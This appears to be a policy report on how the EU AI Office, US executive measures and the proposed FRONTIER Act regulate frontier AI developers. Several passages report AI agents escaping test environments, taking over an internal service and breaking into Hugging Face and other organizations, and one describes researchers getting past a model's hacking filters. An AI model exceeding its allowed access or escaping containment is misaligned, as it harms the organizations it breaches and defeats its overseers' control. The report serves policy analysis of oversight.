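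When an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can order the developer to reduce that risk. The developer may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.

The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, or require the developer to withdraw or recall it. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, without first opening formal proceedings. This is the nearest European equivalent to an emergency order, but the Commission must first make a provisional finding that the developer has broken the Act, however serious the risk.

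Finally, Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can incur one by breaking its duties, withholding information, denying access to a model or ignoring an order. If OpenAI took in $70 billion in a full year, its maximum fine would be

0.03 × $70 billion = $2.1 billion.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The company can see the evidence in the file. The Commission generally has five years from the end of the violation to act, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, lower or raise the fine.

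### Models still in training

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers conclude that the Office can't regulate testing, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Four members of the European Parliament complain in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that this gap leaves Europeans "unprotected". One of them, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act.

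The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told the news agency AFP that the rules cover any provider "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said more precisely that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

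No court has ruled on how far the AI Office's powers extend to unreleased models, and the Act's explanatory text gives some support to each side. Recital 97 says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but then excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before release.

| Duty or power | Before the model is on the EU market | Once it is on the EU market |
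|---|---|---|
| Notification that a model will pass the compute threshold | Applies if the developer plans to sell the model in the EU | Applies |
| Request for information | Disputed for an unreleased model, but the Office can ask about the developer's released models | Applies |
| Evaluation | Disputed; the Commission claims the power after an escape that affects the EU | Applies |
| Order to reduce risk | Disputed in the same way | Applies |
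| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | The Commission may be able to block release in the EU, but has no express power to stop training | Applies |
| Fine | Possible only if the developer already had a duty and broke it | Applies |

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. That is true only if the Act already covers a model at that stage, which is disputed.

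Even if its reading is right, the Commission can act only after something has gone wrong. Before the Hugging Face break-in, the Office could not have made OpenAI prove that its test environment was sealed. A developer can also train a model outside Europe and keep it for internal use. Losing access to the EU market would then be no penalty as far as that model is concerned.

### Staff, money and outside experts

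In June 2026 the Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave the European Parliament these figures, Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most people in the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Other counts are a little lower. The New Indian Express put the whole Office at around 125 in October, and The Next Web put the unit at 36 in August.

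The total overstates how many people regulate frontier developers. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, and four of them deal with subjects such as robotics, innovation and health. The number of staff able to examine a frontier model is probably closer to 40 than 140. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff.

The AI Office was slow to fill senior posts. It had no head of AI safety from its creation in June 2024 until December 2025, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. It still lacked a lead scientific adviser at that point. By August 2026 it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to that role, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

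A Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts helps make up for the small staff. Its members serve renewable two-year terms, and most work at universities. They include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and Markus Anderljung, the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the panel can request information and formally alert the Office to a systemic risk. An alert can lead to an evaluation, so the panel can put pressure on a reluctant Office, although the Commission makes the decision.

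The Commission's page on the Office lists no separate budget, which makes it hard to compare the Office's resources with the British institute's £60 million a year. Critics focus on staffing. Benifei told AFP that the Office needs more technical staff, political backing and operational independence. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, agreed that it needs "far more people and technical expertise".

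### What the Office has done with its powers

The Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq gives August 29. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because he is a lawyer who represents model developers and describes dealing with the Office at first hand.

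Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate procedure for AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. But for general-purpose models, Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request, so a developer could be fined for ignoring one whatever its title.

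Virkkunen told reporters that the Office had sent questions about safety to about 10 companies with the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data to about 20 others. The recipients included Chinese companies, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24 (*Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Office also sent guidance on how outside evaluation should work.

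On November 6 the Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from tests. Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked about every breach of containment, any effects on the EU and what the companies had changed since. Members of the Scientific Panel contributed questions.

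In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explained why the Commission was questioning the two companies again. Both had filed incident reports, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In her view, the companies don't always know what their agents are doing. If so, many incidents will go unreported despite a reporting duty, unless the regulator also requires companies to monitor their agents.

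By early December the Commission had announced no formal proceedings, evaluation, corrective order or fine under these rules. Several news outlets have called these requests an investigation, but in November Virkkunen described opening investigations as a step the Commission could still take.

### The burden on European companies

In July 2025 executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone parts of the Act for two years, complaining of unclear and overlapping rules. The maximum fine, like compliance costs, can burden small companies most. For a company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million rather than 3 percent of turnover. A company with turnover of €50 million could therefore in theory be fined 30 percent of it, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

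The European Commission accepted part of the complaint when it proposed amending the Act, acknowledging that its consultations had found problems that could jeopardize key provisions. The resulting amendments, which took effect in July 2026, postpone the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the duties on general-purpose models already apply.

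Defenders of those duties can point out that the safety requirements fall on very few companies, most of them American or Chinese. American developers must meet the same requirements as Mistral if they want to sell in Europe. The open letter argues that full enforcement would benefit European companies. One likely benefit is that a European business building a product on someone else's model would learn the model's limits from the developer instead of paying to find them itself.

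This reply is convincing for frontier models but less so for the Act as a whole, since the rules on high-risk uses apply to many ordinary businesses. A country that wanted only a frontier regulator could adopt the rules on frontier models without those on high-risk uses.

### Delay and political pressure

The Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about escaped models 113 days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and 96 days after the Office gained its enforcement powers. It had sent more general questions in August. This is a poor start for an agency that might have to stop a dangerous model within hours.

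Virkkunen responds that enforcement always begins with requests for information. The Commission also has reason to be careful, because OpenAI could challenge a hasty order in court by arguing that the Act doesn't cover testing. Regnier adds that the rules have already forced companies to hand over information, though he gave no details. The Commission could move faster by ordering interim measures, but it has not yet done so against an AI developer, and its staff would need to establish a probable violation very quickly.

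Political pressure may be harder to overcome than procedure. The Office answers to the same Commission that negotiates with Washington over trade. An EU official admitted to AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. The Commission has nevertheless punished American companies under other laws. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million for violating the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment. That suggests it is willing to fine a large American company, but withdrawing a model that European businesses use every day would hurt those businesses too.

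A foreign government can also obstruct access directly. It took the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after American export-control orders, and the official said the problem could arise again. The threat of a fine is little help when a developer's own government forbids it to share the model. The official and Benifei want Europe to build more of its own AI technology, and Benifei proposes a publicly funded laboratory modeled on CERN, the European physics center. That would make Europe less dependent in the long run, but the Office would need access to American models in the meantime.

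## Restriction by executive order: the American reviews of 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly tell who was a foreign national, so it switched both models off for everyone. Ten days before the department's order, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of new models and disclaimed any power to license them. Critics say the department's action made the review voluntary in name only, and so a de facto form of licensing.

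### What the order set up

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that only about 50 organizations got access at first. Some officials wanted the government to examine such models early, while others feared that safety reviews would stifle innovation. Drafts of the order reportedly gave the government 90 days with each model (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*). Trump planned to sign a version in May but called off the ceremony, reportedly after several technology executives objected. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). The order he signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days.

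The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to design the review. Much of the work went to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks, and to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, has only a consulting role. The review has three steps:

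1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's cyber capabilities.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that will have early access.

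The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after that. It also gives no criteria for choosing the partners.

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model would not be covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon. Early access also depends on a planned release, so this review would probably have missed the unreleased main model in the Hugging Face break-in.

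The order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, and it sets no penalty for developers that do not take part. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not use it to hold the government to the 30 days.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, before the review existed. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, for the general public, has filters that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations that defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then got past some of Fable 5's filters and had it identify software flaws, and the government learned of their report.

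At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a license before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply.

The government published no reasons. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on June 16. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision had not gone through interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P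 Global (2026).

On June 26 Lutnick let a group of trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The controls lasted 18 days, and most users went without Fable for about 19 days.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research.

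It is doubtful that the suspension prevented any harm. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including some from competitors, could identify the same flaws. If so, an attacker gained almost nothing from the bypass, and the suspension burdened users heavily for little benefit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion. It also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments, so the only public account of that finding is Anthropic's.

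The government could reply that the bypass mattered as a warning. Fable contains the full abilities of Mythos behind its filters, and someone who gets past the filters once may find a way to get past all of them. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a technique that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. But this would be a reason to suspend any powerful model with similar safeguards, and Anthropic warned that that standard would halt new releases across the industry.

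### Using export law to stop a model

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department can impose this requirement by sending a single company a confidential "is informed" letter.

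Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds that the models' reported capabilities provide a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. But the law firm knows of no precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable over the internet receives only its answers, not its weights. The department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the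 department lacked the power to control it.

The best argument for the department's position is that access can leak technology. A foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough to make access an export, because people can also reverse-engineer software from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

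Members of Congress questioned the new use of export controls in a June 18 letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

Even if the order was lawful, export control is a poor substitute for a power to suspend dangerous models. It applies to foreigners, and the models went offline for Americans only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A developer that checked identities could have kept serving Americans. A similar letter also would not have stopped American staff from training or testing a dangerous model inside the company.

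### OpenAI's limited launch

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it released it first to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. Chief executive Sam Altman called the change "bad news". OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

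Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that by mid-July, government officials were deciding which organizations would get early access to the latest models (reposted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices themselves. A White House official replied that the government does not give approvals for private companies' releases.

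That denial is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's own words. When he lifted the controls on June 30, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as GovConWire reported.

### The secret framework

The administration finished the permanent version of the review in early August but declined to publish it. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and on October 13, according to Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

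The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) summarizes some details leaked to Axios. The review reportedly covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself. The government examines them in secure environments, and the developer's own employees have limited use of the new model for 30 days.

If the leak is accurate, the review exempts open models, which nobody can recall after release. The exemption does spare open-source developers, many of them small, from waiting for a government review.

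### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though none would alone. Conner says the government now sets the standards a model must meet and decides who may use it early and when the public may have it. He argues that companies comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic. He later returned to the subject on the legal website Lawfare.

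OpenAI's launch is good evidence for this. The company changed its plans two weeks after the order to Anthropic, against its chief executive's stated wishes, and opened the model to everyone only once the government agreed. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, also suggested that developers consider leaving up to 30 days in their release schedules for government access.

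Conner goes further than the evidence when he says that the administration punishes companies for refusing its requests. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with the government for weeks before the launch, and it mentions no refused request in either of its accounts. The order followed a report from Amazon. Other developers could learn from the episode that cooperating before a release does not protect a company afterward. That gives them a reason to seek explicit approval, but it is not a penalty for refusal.

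The order makes the review voluntary, and nobody has identified a legal penalty for staying out. That matters less when the same government can invoke export controls within days of a release. Until a developer declines a request and releases its model anyway, nobody can be sure what the consequences of refusing would be. Still, "de facto licensing" is a fair description of how GPT-5.6 reached the public and how Fable returned to it. The reviews since August are harder to judge because the government has not published how they work.

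The defense that the government acts quickly is stronger. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass told Fortune (2026) that officials had needed "just two weeks" to protect both security and American leadership in AI. The waits were indeed short:

| Model | Start of restriction | End of restriction | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, for selected organizations | June 12 | June 26 | 14 |
| Fable 5 | June 12 | June 30 | 18 |
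| GPT-5.6 | June 26 | July 8 | 12 |

The Commerce Department acted against Fable three days after its release, while the European AI Office took months to send specific questions about the Hugging Face break-in. The department was faster partly because it skipped an interagency review and a written explanation. If Anthropic's tests are right, a technical comparison with other models beforehand would have shown that the bypass added little.

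Nothing guarantees that later reviews will be as quick. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, objects that nobody has defined when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension or what happens when they run out. She wants the model released by default when the 30 days end, unless the government invokes a specific legal power to hold it back. She considers a review before release reasonable in principle but objects to how the government runs it.

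There is also a serious case for secrecy. Attackers could learn from a published benchmark which abilities to look for in a model, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. These risks justify classifying the test questions and detailed results, but not hiding deadlines or the number of models reviewed. The order itself classifies only the benchmarking process. De Mooy points to a precedent in older export controls, which published limits such as the length of an encryption key but kept the government's assessment methods classified. This let companies work out their obligations without learning how intelligence agencies broke codes.

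### Incumbents and disfavored companies

Critics of regulation have long warned that a licensing power protects established companies and lets politicians punish firms they dislike. Unpublished criteria make both easier. A company cannot prove that it has met a standard it has never seen, and a large company can more easily send people to Washington to find out what officials want.

De Mooy reports that about 100 organizations had early access to frontier models in August, and that nobody had published how the government chose them. She expects that researchers, smaller firms and civil-society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place. While Anthropic was seeking the return of its models, it promised the government dedicated teams and computing power, which a small developer could not afford to do.

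The evidence that the government punished a company it disliked is weaker. Suspicion was natural, because the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". But OpenAI also had to limit a launch, and Anthropic had its models back within three weeks. The government ordered Anthropic but only asked OpenAI, which may be because Anthropic's models had already been released and OpenAI's had not. Leicht thinks, in *Locked Down*, that such moves come from improvisation rather than malice. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot rule out either explanation, and a company with a real grievance could not prove it.

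Conner also worries about future abuse. A president could give his own party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other party, or hold back a model that competes with a company in which his family has invested. Conner does not claim that either has happened.

The Blaze, a conservative outlet, objects that arbitrary pauses give China time to steal American technology or overtake American developers, though it accepts that a pause also gives institutions time to repair weaknesses. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported in late June that some in the industry had begun to long for Biden-style regulation. Their preference is understandable, since a company can plan around a strict rule more easily than around an unknown one.

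An essay in War on the Rocks uses the fear of regulatory capture to argue for a regulator. In June one company's untested claims led the government to act against another company's product, and no institution was responsible for checking those claims first. If that is capture, refusing to create an agency does not prevent it. The essay proposes an agency better insulated from industry and politicians than the present arrangement. This is persuasive only if Congress can provide that insulation, because a poorly insulated agency would give the same officials stronger powers.

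Anthropic says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner would let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Since September the administration has relied more on promises and coordination. On September 29 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to set up strong internal controls to monitor what their models can do, create internal teams to run those controls, have an independent committee supervise the teams, and cooperate with outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal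 force.

Company representatives met government officials early in December to discuss the next steps, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. The companies have committed to setting up the internal teams and hiring the outside auditors by the end of 2026. The White House says the companies want the independent committee to meet by January 31, 2027, after which it will judge whether they have kept to the accord. Because the companies are setting up the committee, its independence will depend heavily on who chooses and pays its members. A company could leave the accord without a penalty, though it might be liable under consumer-protection law if it lied to its customers about an audit.

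A reported plan would go further by creating an industry-funded body under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. The body would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization funded by brokerage firms. The Authority writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them, while the Commission approves its rules and hears appeals. Expulsion is a powerful threat because federal law requires most brokers that deal with the public to belong. No such law applies to AI developers, so a company could refuse to join an AI version or leave when it disliked a ruling. The new body would have steady funding and could hire outside government pay limits, but it could not compel anyone without an act of Congress.

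On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a former federal prosecutor and once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Force coordinates federal agencies to keep the United States ahead in AI. It must also prepare "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", as quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies among the groups the Force will consult. The Force has 120 days to report. If that period began with the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027.

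The Force has no legal power of its own over developers. Its influence comes from Clayton's other job overseeing intelligence agencies, including the NSA, whose director decides which models the June order covers. This could help the Force turn a worrying test result into a decision quickly. But Clayton must both protect the country's lead in AI and plan for the technology's dangers, and intelligence agencies are not used to explaining themselves in public.

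On November 5 the Justice Department announced its own task force, the only body created since September that can take a company to court. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that it coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and serves as the department's main contact with the Force. It is also supposed to advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

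| Measure | What the government can compel with it | What it cannot compel |
|---|---|---|
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | Nothing directly | Access to a model or a delay in its release |
| Export-control letter | A license before foreign nationals use a model, if courts accept the legal basis | An end to training, or to use by Americans |
| White House Accord | Nothing | Audits, or any change that an auditor recommends |
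| Reported body under the securities regulator | Nothing without a new law | Membership, fees or obedience to its rules |
| Super Intelligence Force | Nothing from developers; it coordinates federal agencies | Reports, tests or a suspension |
| Justice Department task force | Penalties and court orders for breaches of existing law | Restrictions on a dangerous model that breaks no law |

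## A regulator designed in Congress: the FRONTIER Act and its rivals

None of the measures the Trump administration has used could stop an American company from training a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would give the secretary of commerce that power. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with two cosponsors from each party.

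The bill is a shorter successor to the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that the same two members released in June. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, that draft's main features were safety frameworks, outside audits twice a year, penalties of up to $1 million a day, and a three-year ban on state laws about model development. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay by Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, notes that the sponsors took only seven weeks to turn the part on frontier oversight into a bill.

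Progress since then has been slower. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, was pressing for a committee to take up the bill in September and to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no committee action by September 9. Trahan produced a revision on November 19, but Obernolte had not endorsed it by the end of the month. Bills that have not passed die when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs.

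### Three tiers of developer

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses California's compute threshold of 10^26 operations and counts the compute used in later fine-tuning toward it. Developers in each tier must meet that tier's duties and those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Size over the past 36 months | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
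| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register; send the government summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain an independent verification organization |

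Revenue from every source counts, including affiliated companies, so Google's and Meta's advertising income would help put them in the top tier. But a company must pass both tests, so a laboratory that had spent $10 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would not need a framework or an auditor, even though all its models would be internal.

Also, the official in charge may raise the thresholds but not lower them. The bill requires that official to take account of more efficient algorithms, but those are a reason to lower the compute threshold, which only Congress could do. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a dangerous model that falls below the EU's threshold.

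A large developer may not develop, release or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The penalty for not having one is $10,000 a day. This registration differs from licensing because the statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and the government has no power to reject a complete one.

### An agency in one line

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules, receive the reports and license the verification organizations. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates this post. The bill provides no staff, authorizes no budget and doesn't mention CAISI. Large developers would pay fees, but only enough to cover the cost of registration.

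The secretary of commerce would appoint the under secretary. The bill requires no Senate vote and does not protect the under secretary from dismissal, although the White House forced out a CAISI director within days in April.

The new official would have a heavy workload from the start. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes "narrow" authority to make rules after public comment, with three sets due within 180 days. They would cover safety frameworks, verification organizations, and which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger new duties. Large developers would have to have frameworks in place a year after enactment. Very large developers would have to retain a verification organization within a year of the first license, and reports can then be six months apart. If the first license came nine months after enactment, the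 first report might arrive 27 months after enactment.

The secretary could issue emergency orders without such a waiting period. For the first year or two, the government could therefore stop a training run but would receive little of the information needed to decide which one to stop. The bill would also immediately bar states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports.

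### What a verification organization judges

The yearly auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. An independent verification organization judges whether the framework and the developer's conduct are good enough. Its work covers models that a developer uses only internally. To get a license, the organization must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods.

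The developer must give the organization access to any records, systems and staff reasonably necessary for its work. The developer may impose security rules, such as confidentiality, and the organization must describe any serious limit on its access in its report. The report goes to the government and the developer at the same time, so the company cannot soften it first. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the organization has seven days to send a supplementary report. The under secretary can also demand an extra assessment at any time.

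The test for passing is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how large and how probable each is. Suppose that a model is likely to bring benefits worth $500 billion, and has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss is

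0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion,

so the model passes comfortably. Many people would not accept a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe on that scale, especially if the benefits went mostly to the company and its customers. The bill gives no method for putting a price on deaths, and the developer would presumably supply the estimate of benefits. The under secretary's rules could make the test stricter in practice, but could not remove benefits from the calculation.

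### Reporting an incident in 72 hours

Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe one has happened. California allows 15 days. The federal definition of an incident is also broader, because it includes "loss of control" of a model even when nobody is hurt.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI discovered on July 5 that agents had taken over an internal service. If that counted as loss of control, its report under the bill would have been due on July 8, three days before the break-in began. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have argued that it never lost control of agents whose access it could cut off. A rule that named examples, such as a model gaining administrator rights that nobody gave it, would make that argument harder.

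The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Employees could use the confidential channel for reporting incidents, which is open to any member of the public, but a misleading safety framework is not an incident. The bill also does not stop a company from firing an employee for making a report.

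### How hard the emergency standard is to meet

Before stopping a model, the secretary must find that its development, release or internal use presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which is looser than the disaster within hours or days that "imminent" suggests in ordinary English. It defines catastrophic risk much as California does, with the same thresholds of 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in property damage, and requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material".

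On a literal reading, the risk must exist now but the harm can be a year away. A model that could foreseeably help someone release a pathogen next spring would qualify today. A developer would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless, since any risk a model poses now is a present one, and that Congress must have intended something narrower. A court could accept either reading. Congress could settle this by stating how soon the harm must be likely to occur, or that it need not be soon.

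"Material" is vague too. It might mean a probability of one in ten or one in a thousand, and two secretaries could honestly disagree about which.

On July 7, OpenAI had repaired its compromised service and was about to resume testing. To act then, the secretary would have needed a foreseeable route to $1 billion in damage. Such a route exists in principle, because attacks that spread through trusted software can be extremely costly. NotPetya, malicious code that spread through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program in 2017, did about $10 billion in damage by the White House's estimate. But agents had not yet started to collect Hugging Face credentials, and OpenAI's engineers believed their repairs had worked, so a cautious secretary would probably have held back. A correction order would have suited the situation, but the July bill doesn't provide one for risks below the emergency standard.

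Before making a finding, the secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if the department has published methods relevant to the question, so a secretary can avoid that work by publishing none.

The emergency section would be the only legal way for the government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors presumably wanted to prevent another improvised shutdown like Fable's. But the export-control letter to Anthropic was based on concern about foreign military intelligence, and a secretary who gave that reason again could argue that the emergency section did not apply.

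### Trahan's revision

The November version fills several of these gaps. It would establish an Office of AI Security by statute, so no cabinet secretary could abolish it. The Office would be under an assistant secretary, who ranks below an under secretary, but the Senate would have to confirm the nominee, and senators could question them in public. Confirmation can leave a post empty for months, though, and it would not prevent a president from firing the person later.

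The government would assign evaluators to developers and guarantee the evaluators' access. The Office could order specific corrections. Federal law would set a minimum and leave stricter state laws in force. The revision also expands incident reporting, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Developers would face new disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement.

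### From a failed audit to a court

Suppose a very large developer uses an unreleased model for its own research. A verification organization finds that agents being tested could reach the internet through a shared software service, and recommends cutting the connection.

Under the July bill, the developer has 14 days to say what it will do. It answers that its existing barriers are enough, and seven days later the organization signs an opinion that they are not. By day 30, the under secretary has received that opinion and the developer has published a redacted copy of the original report.

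The developer then has no obligation to cut the connection. It has met every deadline, and the bill clearly requires only a description of its response. One line requires the under secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but it appears among the rules for licensing verification organizations and probably applies to them, not to developers. The under secretary can order another assessment, which may reach the same conclusion.

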